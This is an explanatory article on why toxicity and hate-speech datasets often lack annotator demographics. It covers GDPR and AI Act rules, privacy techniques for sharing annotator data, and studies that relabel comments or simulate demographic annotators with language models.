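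In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted guidelines on research data, as Malta's regulator, the IDPC, announced in *EDPB brings clarity to data processing for scientific research* (2026). According to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*, researchers may seek consent for each project once they know its purpose, or combine broad consent with "dynamic" consent, which people can update over time. Both approaches require someone to track who uses the data and stay in touch with the annotators, which is hardly possible when anyone can download the dataset.

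Papers on hate-speech datasets rarely discuss privacy, consent or law. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, only 14 papers state that an ethics board approved the research or exempted it from review. Another 27 discuss ethical questions without mentioning a review, though some of these projects may have had one. Anonymisation is the most common topic, discussed in 21 papers, but the two usual methods protect the people who wrote the posts rather than the annotators. Researchers either publish only a post's identifier, so that a deleted post also disappears from the dataset, or remove identifying details from the text. Nine papers discuss the well-being of annotators, participants or researchers.

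Wang and colleagues do not count how many teams withheld annotator attributes for privacy reasons. Privacy cannot fully explain the missing data, because a team can publish a summary table for a large annotator pool at little risk, and more than half of the surveyed datasets lack even such a table.

### Annotators' data under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to research teams based in the EU, wherever their annotators live. It generally does not apply to an American team with American annotators, so it cannot explain why so many American datasets lack annotator attributes.

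Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. The list, which *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, includes racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, health, and sex life or sexual orientation, but not age, education or nationality. For dataset makers, the most relevant exceptions are the annotator's explicit consent and scientific research that has a basis in law and suitable safeguards.

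An annotator's labels can be personal data too. In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice of the EU (2025), in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, considered comments by former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. An EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, had replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court made three points that matter for annotation:

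- Personal opinions are necessarily closely linked to the person who holds them. A label from descriptive annotation is such an opinion, so it relates to the annotator even if the text is about someone else.
- Data with codes instead of names are not personal data for everyone in all cases. They may be personal for the team that holds the key but anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone.
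- The duty to inform people depends on the position of the organisation that collects the data, at the time of collection. A team that can identify its annotators must tell them who will receive their data, even if the recipients will not be able to identify them.

The case was about a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the EDPB draws on it in interpreting the GDPR.

The second point helps a team that shares data with one trusted laboratory more than a team that puts a file online. The EDPB would have a team that publishes a file consider everyone who might obtain it, which can include annotators' colleagues and neighbours, investigative journalists and criminals. The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice for every person in the file, though it need not be zero. If one annotator in 1,000 is identifiable, the whole file counts as containing personal data unless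 the team handles that person's data separately. A team that wants an anonymous file will therefore be tempted to remove the annotators with the rarest profiles.

McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* summarises the draft's three tests. Data are anonymous if no unique combination of attributes singles out one person, nobody can link the file to other data about the same person, and nobody can draw specific and meaningful conclusions about a person from it. Data that fail any of these tests need a closer look. Annotator-level labels will often fail the first test even without demographic attributes, because a list of 350 judgements is almost certainly unique to one annotator. The closer look would then focus on whether anyone could realistically connect that list to a person.

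A team can legally publish a file that contains personal data, but it needs a legal basis and must inform the annotators and respect their rights. Those rights are difficult to respect once strangers have copies of the file.

These rules may still change. According to the privacy association IAPP, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend the GDPR's definition of personal data in response to the ruling, but a Council draft from February 2026 removed the change. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

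### Permission to test for bias under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act originally let developers of high-risk systems use special categories of data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. The Act does not list ordinary content moderation as a high-risk use, so developers of moderation classifiers could not rely on this permission.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) moved the permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to developers and users of all other AI systems and models. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP. Article 4a already applies, although the main obligations for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A company can now use it to test whether a toxicity classifier agrees less well with Black or gay annotators, provided the test is strictly necessary to find a bias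 that is likely to lead to illegal discrimination, harm fundamental rights or endanger people's health or safety.

The EU's data protection authorities had asked for the strict-necessity condition in January 2026, as the National Law Review reports. The company must also show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.

Two further conditions rule out Article 4a as a basis for publishing annotator attributes. The company may not give other parties access to the sensitive data, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. An outside auditor therefore cannot repeat the test on the same data. To share such data, a company needs another legal basis, such as explicit consent. The article also states that it creates no obligation to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk, so a company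 with such a system can choose not to check how its classifier treats different groups of annotators.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on content moderation, does not require platforms to disclose who labelled their training data. Under Article 15, all but the smallest companies must report on their use of automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate, but they do not have to break these figures down by annotator group.

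Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring disclosure about annotators, because very large platforms must describe the qualifications and language skills of the people who moderate content for them. This could cover some annotators if a platform trains its classifier on its moderators' decisions, but not contractors who only label training data. The article also does not require platforms to report moderators' race, age or politics.

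Very large platforms must also assess whether their services, including their moderation systems, create risks of discrimination. Under Article 40, approved researchers can request internal data to study such risks, and could try to obtain annotator data this way. The platform may object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, and it cannot provide attributes it never recorded.

### Sharing data without publishing everything

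Under controlled access, researchers apply to use the data and either receive a copy under an agreement or work in a secure environment that the file never leaves. An auditor with full access can do everything a public level 4 file would allow, including comparing small groups and estimating how strict each annotator was. The technical restrictions matter more than the agreement. The EDPB counts effective and permanent limits on access as protection, but it does not treat a contractual promise as equivalent to a legal prohibition, because people can change or ignore contracts.

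The main disadvantage is that whoever controls the data chooses the auditors. A company could refuse a known critic, or take a year to reply. An independent archive would be a better gatekeeper, and it could also run simple audits itself. The texts are often already public, so an auditor could send in a system's scores for them, and the archive would report how closely those scores agree with each group of annotators.

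A dataset maker can publish tables of how each group voted on each text, as in the DICES example where 16 of 23 Black annotators called a reply unsafe. An auditor can score any system against these tables. They do not show how much individual annotators differ in strictness, which the auditor needs to calculate a correct margin of error, but the dataset maker can publish that spread separately for each group.

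Tables of votes by demographic group protect annotators poorly when panels are small. If 16% of a pool is LGBTQ+ and five people judge each comment, about two thirds of the comments with any LGBTQ+ annotator have exactly one, and the table shows how that person voted. Updating a table can also expose people in larger groups. If a new version shows 15 of 22 votes instead of 16 of 23, anyone who knows who withdrew also knows how that person voted.

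**Noise.** Differential privacy limits what a reader can learn about any one person from published statistics. For every possible result, it requires that

probability of the result with the person's data ≤ e^ε × probability without them

and the same with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. For a single count to which each person adds at most one vote, the usual method adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1.4/ε votes.

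With ε at 1, this would have little effect on a single comparison. The margin of error for the 34-point gap between Black and White annotators in the DICES example would rise from about 27 points to 31. But each annotator judged all 350 conversations, and every published count reveals a little more about that person. To keep the total ε at 1, the simplest method would add noise with a standard deviation of about 495 votes to each count from a group of 23 people. More efficient methods need much less noise, but still more than 23 votes.

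Adding noise works far better for averages over large groups. Kumar and colleagues had about 2,800 LGBTQ+ annotators. If each rated 20 comments, one person could change the number of ratings matched by a system by at most 20. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 28 ratings out of 56,000, or 0.05 percentage points. An archive could tell an auditor how well a system agrees with LGBTQ+ annotators overall, with almost no loss of accuracy, but not how they judged a particular comment.

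**Less invasive questions.** Dataset makers can also collect less sensitive information. Fleisig and colleagues tested this with a language model that predicts how offensive each annotator in the toxicity data finds a comment, on a scale from 0 to 4. The table shows the average gap between its predictions and the real ratings.

| What the model knew about the annotator | Average error |
|---|---|
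| Nothing | 0.88 |
| Full demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers on online habits, experiences and opinions | 0.79 |
| Race, social media use and whether toxic posts are a problem | 0.79 |
| Full demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

Three questions were as useful as the full set of demographics, and so was the survey without any demographics. The questions about sexual orientation and transgender identity, which were the most sensitive, may have added nothing, since a version without them had an error of 0.77.

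The ranking of individual questions is less reliable. A model given only the annotator's gender had an error of 1.0, worse than the model given no information about the annotator, although it could have ignored gender. Differences between training runs may therefore be large.

The best result, 0.69, may also be partly due to the privacy problem, because the model could have learned the habits of individual annotators. Combining demographics with survey answers made nearly every profile unique, and Fleisig and colleagues divided the data by comment, so most annotators in the test set probably also appeared in the training set. Orlikowski and colleagues later found that models learned individual habits in other datasets.

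The three questions protect annotators better than a full profile does, but not completely. On average, 31 annotators gave each possible combination of answers, with a standard deviation of 142, so a few combinations are very common and many others probably apply to only a handful of people. One of the questions is also about race, a special category of data under the GDPR.

An audit needs annotators' group membership even when a model predicts their ratings well. Fleisig and colleagues built a model to estimate how the people targeted by a comment would rate it, and reduced the error in predicting the target group's average rating from 0.76 to 0.59. They needed to know each annotator's groups to train and test the model. With only the three answers, an auditor could check whether a system agrees less with Black annotators than with White ones, but could not make the same comparison for gay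 or religious annotators.

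## What researchers do when annotator demographics are missing

If nobody recorded the annotators' demographics, or the people who hold the records will not share them, researchers can recruit new annotators, ask for their demographics and have them judge the texts. They can also ask a language model to answer as a member of a particular group. This is much cheaper and faster than recruiting people, but the model's answers may not match the views of anyone in the group.

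### Asking a thousand people what fair moderation is

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) asked whether people agree about equal treatment in moderation. They recruited 500 people through Mechanical Turk and 500 through Prolific, for about $4,000 in total. Each person saw 20 pairs of comments. Each pair contained a comment from Civil Comments that mentioned a group, such as Catholics, and an automatic rewrite that mentioned a different group, such as women. Participants said whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and keep the other, then guessed what the average American would say. At least ten people judged each of the 1,500 pairs, which the team had picked because earlier annotators disagreed about them.

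The table shows the odds that annotators accepted unequal treatment, relative to a comparison group and with the other attributes held constant.

| Annotators | Compared with | Own view | Guess about the average American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 38 or older | Under 38 | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 1.10 (not significant) | 1.13 |
| High school | Bachelor's degree | 0.79 | 0.72 |
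| White | Non-White | 0.94 (not significant) | 0.91 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 0.94 (not significant) | 1.25 |

An odds ratio of 0.81 means that if 25% of Democrats accept unequal treatment, about 21% of otherwise similar independents do. The paper's summary lists race and LGBTQ+ identity among the attributes that affect fairness preferences, but both were significant only for guesses about other Americans. The discussion also describes younger annotators as keener on equal treatment, but the odds ratio of 0.85 in the table means that older annotators were. The p-values are probably too low, because the regression treats one person's 20 answers as independent.

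Lerner and colleagues then trained classifiers on the answers of different groups to predict whether people would want two comments treated alike. A developer could use these predictions to train a fairer moderation system, but the researchers did not test a system that anyone uses. The next table shows the classifiers' balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

| Training labels | Tested on non-White annotators' labels | Tested on White annotators' labels |
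|---|---|---|
| Non-White annotators' | 55.6% | 58.1% |
| White annotators' | 58.4% | 66.5% |
| Everyone's | 57.4% | 64.5% |

The classifier trained on White annotators' labels predicted non-White annotators' labels better than the one trained on non-White annotators' labels. White annotators' labels were easier to predict regardless of which group supplied the training labels. The researchers suggest that the amount of data and the disagreement within each group may contribute to these results.

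They also combined the separate groups' classifiers by majority vote, giving each group equal weight regardless of how many labels it had supplied. This ensemble did significantly better than a single classifier trained on all the data for nine of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and significantly worse for none. The improvement may not come from how the annotators were grouped, because combining several models usually improves accuracy and there was no comparison with an ensemble trained on random groups of annotators.

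The ensemble also widened the accuracy gap between White and non-White annotators from 6.5 to 7.9 percentage points, and the gap between older and younger annotators from 5.5 to 10.4. The largest gain, for non-White Republican women aged 38 or over, depends on the labels of five people.

All the classifier results use annotators' guesses about what the average American considers fair, because most of the older data the team added for training did not include annotators' own opinions. A classifier that predicts these guesses well may still be poor at predicting what non-White annotators themselves consider fair.

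### Wikipedia comments with new labels

Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025), in *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*, had master's students in data science relabel 1,983 Wikipedia comments from Jigsaw's first Kaggle competition. The original dataset had only majority labels. Of the relabelled comments, 1,561 received four or five judgements. Each student labelled about 200 comments for course credit, which implies roughly 40 students.

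The new labels broadly agreed with the old ones. Agreement among the students was moderate (an alpha of 0.57), so the team reread 60 comments on which the students had split three to two. The researchers thought 46 of these were a matter of opinion. Twelve of the 60 attacked something other than a person, such as somebody's edits. The team also found that classifiers miss fewer toxic comments when the training labels give more weight to the minority of annotators who see toxicity, though a site that does this should expect more false alarms.

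Pachinger and colleagues released each annotator's labels but no individual attributes. They describe only the pool as a whole, in which 30% were registered as women and most people were between 19 and 26 and came from Eastern Europe. Researchers therefore can't use the data to compare men with women. The 2017 file on Wikipedia comments is still the better source for that comparison.

### Reclaimed slurs

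Some members of targeted groups use slurs among themselves as a sign of friendship or pride, and classifiers often flag posts that do this. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), 21 people judged posts containing a slur that targets their own community. The study used 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (a slur against gay people) and the b-word. The researchers recruited through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers and paid each person $45. The paper gives conflicting numbers of annotators for two of the slurs, but its counts of missing answers are consistent with nine annotators for the b-word and six for each of the others.

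Annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech, first if the writer belonged to the community and then if the writer did not. The researchers therefore did not have to guess a writer's race from dialect. The table shows the average difference between the share of annotators who said yes and Perspective's score for identity attacks.

| Slur | Writer assumed to belong to the community | Writer assumed to be an outsider |
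|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's scores fit the annotators' judgements much better if the writer is an outsider (a gap of 0.14) than if the writer is an insider (0.42). Perspective scored every one of these posts at least 0.40. A gap of 0.14 is about as low as can be expected with six annotators. If a community is evenly split on a post, the share of six random members on either side will differ from 50% by about 16 percentage points on average, so even a score that matched the whole community's view exactly would show a gap of about that size. The 0.42 gap is far too large to be explained by the small number of annotators.

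The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because an identity-attack score is not a prediction of how many people want a post reported. The team also selected posts that the open classifier Detoxify had rated either highly toxic or not toxic. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data, as Perspective presumably was in part, so the sample may leave out posts on which Perspective would have been unsure.

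Annotators from the same community often disagreed. Alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 for all three slurs when they judged whether to report a post by a fellow member. Interviewees told Chance and colleagues that upbringing and country affected how people understood the words. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they thought of it as a word for gay men. A platform that recruits a few Black or gay annotators to settle such cases might get different decisions from another few.

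### Why new labels do not identify the old annotators

Labels from new annotators can show that a system fits one group's views better than another's, but not who labelled the data that trained it. Suppose the original annotators called 35% of texts toxic, and in a new study group A calls 40% of the same texts toxic and group B calls 30%. The original pool could have been an even mix of A and B, all A using a narrower definition of toxicity, or all B using a broader one. Opinions may also have changed since the original labelling. Without a record of the original pool, researchers cannot tell which explanation is correct.

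When researchers collect new labels from annotators with known demographics, the group that agrees most with the old labels is not necessarily the one whose views those labels reflect. A group can match the old labels best simply because more of its members supplied new labels, as with the Reddit scores that Pei and Jurgens examined.

The new labels also cover little of the training data. Pachinger and colleagues relabelled about 1% of the competition's comments. These studies chose comments that were mild, contentious or full of slurs, so their results do not describe the rest, and a company that retrains its classifier on the old data still won't know whose judgements it is reproducing. A random sample of the same size would be enough to estimate how often the old labels conflict with each group's current views, provided the new annotators came from known groups.

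### Whose answers a model gives by default

Before asking a language model to imitate a demographic group, researchers need to know which annotators its ratings are closest to when the prompt names no group. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the annotators of POPQUORN. On the five-point offensiveness scale, the models' ratings were 0.22 and 0.19 points further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators'. The distance also grew by about 0.01 points for each year of an annotator's age, or 0.4 points between the ages of 25 and 65. Gender made no significant difference.

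The study found no clear default persona, because demographics explained little of the distance between models' ratings and people's. Even a model that perfectly matched the pool's average ratings would be somewhat closer to White annotators than to others, because most POPQUORN annotators are White.

Newer tests show the same pattern. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models' ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy with those of different annotator groups. When given no demographic profile, every model was closest to college-educated annotators, and every model tuned to follow instructions, as chatbots are, was closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones. The exact gap is uncertain because each comment had so few Black annotators, but the order stayed the same when the researchers matched the number of annotators.

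Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, looked for mismatches between models and annotators beyond American demographic categories. They tested four small models on moderation datasets and examined cases where a model chose a label that no annotator had chosen. All four models diverged systematically from annotators in Sub-Saharan Africa in these cases. Such cases must be rare in D3CODE, where the annotators of each comment together used 92% of the available labels on average.

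### Giving the model a profile

Researchers who simulate an annotator add a description to the prompt, such as "You are a Black woman with a college degree". Occhipinti and colleagues tested whether this brings a model's ratings closer to those of real people who fit the description. For the instruction-tuned models, the average effect was close to zero, but it differed by group. On offensiveness, a Black profile lowered the similarity between the models' ratings and Black annotators' ratings by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to moving about 30% of a model's answers one step further away on the five-point rating scale. Similarity fell by 0.035 for women and 0.087 for Black women. Larger models were no better at using profiles.

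The models exaggerated differences between groups and sometimes produced differences that the real annotators did not show. When ratings were converted to the five-point scale, Black annotators rated comments about 0.2 points above the average of all annotators, while giving the models a Black annotator's profile raised their ratings by 0.3 points. The models already tended to rate comments too high, so this increase moved their ratings further from those of the annotators they were supposed to match. Real men and women gave almost identical ratings, but the models rated comments about 0.17 points more offensive with a woman's profile than with a man's, so an auditor who relied on them would report a gender gap that the real annotators do not have.

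Demographic profiles can help on other data. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of eight attributes with five open models. On the toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues, four of the five models agreed better with annotators when the prompt contained one to three attributes. The largest gain raised a chance-corrected agreement score from 0.276 to 0.323. Including all eight attributes never gave the best result, but the full profile is only one of 255 possible combinations, and the best of that many will often beat the baseline by luck. On offensiveness, only two models improved, both with prompts that mentioned race.

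*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* also gave the models irrelevant details, such as a zodiac sign or a house number, as a control. These sometimes changed the ratings more than demographics did, though not in a consistent direction.

Simulated annotators are also too similar to one another. Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, had Llama 2, an older model, imitate the annotators of two datasets. In HS-Brexit, agreement (alpha) was 0.35 among the six human annotators and between 0.58 and 0.81 among the six simulated ones. In a dataset of abusive messages to chatbots, seven of the eight human annotators most resembled the same persona, a White British woman, and six of the eight personas were no annotator's closest match.

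In HS-Brexit, the persona of a Muslim migrant best matched two annotators from the Western control group. The wording of the task may partly explain this result. A prompt printed in the paper asks whether a tweet expresses "hate towards Brexit", while the human annotators looked for hate speech in tweets about Brexit and immigration. These questions can have different answers for the same tweet, because many tweets that attack immigrants support Brexit.

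### Predicting a group instead of a person

Simulation might work better for a group's average, because individual quirks cancel out. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on DICES, D3CODE and POPQUORN in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*. Demographic profiles hardly improved predictions of individual answers but did improve predictions of the share of a group that would call a text offensive. For models without further training, adding profiles reduced the mean squared error for groups from 0.263 to 0.230, or the typical error from about 51 percentage points to 48. Much of this error is unavoidable because many groups have only one or two members per text.

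Even this improvement may not come from knowledge about groups. A model given only the text will usually give the same yes-or-no answer for everyone, so it predicts that either 0% or 100% of people find the text offensive. Any added detail that makes its answers vary will bring the prediction closer to a divided vote. Zodiac signs might do this too, so comparing demographic profiles with irrelevant ones would show how much of the gain comes from demographics.

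Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the best case for simulation in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, rather than giving the models an identity. They checked the answers for 120 comments against the opinions of about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people per comment. Models including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 predicted these percentages better than individual people asked the same question, even those who belonged to the group. For women, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels.

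That is an advantage for a team that can afford only one label per text, but it is a low standard for an audit. On a comment that half of women find toxic, the average of four women's labels has a standard error of 25 percentage points. Sampling error also shrinks when an auditor averages over many comments and women, but averaging does not remove the error of a model that consistently overestimates women's objections.

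Amin and colleagues found that the model they tested on DICES made larger errors for narrower groups and for racial minorities. They also found that people were significantly better than most models at estimating how men's and non-binary people's views of each comment differed. So the models are weakest on small groups and on differences between groups, both of which an annotator-group audit measures.

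### The circularity of simulated groups

Researchers can check whether a simulated group resembles the real one only if they have labels from real people whose group membership they know. Every test described above depends on a dataset with such labels. Researchers cannot run these tests on a dataset without annotator attributes, and plausible answers from the model do not replace them. If an auditor finds that a classifier agrees more with simulated White annotators than with simulated Black ones, the cause could be the classifier or the simulation.

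An auditor who recruits members of a group to check a simulation of their labels may no longer need the simulation. Suppose the share of texts that people call toxic has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across members of the group. To check that the simulated average is right to within three points, the auditor needs about 170 members, each judging many texts. Their labels would already show how the group rates those texts.

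A simulation validated on POPQUORN may not work on a dataset without annotator attributes, because results so far have often not carried over from one dataset to another. Profiles improved most models' agreement with the toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues but made several models worse on offensiveness. The best set of attributes also differed between models, and finding it required the real annotators' labels. The datasets used for validation are also public, so a model may have been trained on them and do better on them than on new data.

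Simulation cannot identify the original annotators either. Even a perfect imitation of how Black women judge comments today would not show whether any Black women labelled a dataset in 2017.

### Cost, validity and what each method can answer

Amin and colleagues paid non-binary participants $1.40 to label 24 comments, or about six cents per label. Comparing two groups reliably on one comment takes about 93 people from each. At that rate, labels cost about $11 per comment, or $11,000 for 1,000 comments, before platform fees. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, GPT-4o produced more than 31,000 answers with demographic profiles, and others without them, for $54 in total.

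Finding annotators from small groups can be harder than paying them. Chance and colleagues kept their survey open from October 2024 to April 2025, received 54 replies and ended up with 21 annotators. Amin and colleagues could not recruit as many non-binary people as women or men. Simulating annotators with a model saves the most work for these groups, but it is also hardest to justify for them because the model's answers are least reliable.

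| Audit question | New annotators with known attributes | Simulated annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Does a system agree less with one group than with another? | Yes, with enough people per group | Only after a check against real members on similar texts |
| How much do members of a group disagree? | Yes, if several judge each text | Poorly, because simulated answers are too uniform |
| Do old labels fit a group's views today? | Yes, for a random sample of the texts | Only after the same check |
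| Who produced the old labels? | No | No |

A cheaper compromise would be to use a model to find the texts on which groups are likely to disagree and pay people to judge only those. The evidence so far is poor, since GPT-4 could not pick out such conversations in DICES. A random sample is safer, and it lets the auditor estimate how often a system goes against a group's judgement across the whole dataset.
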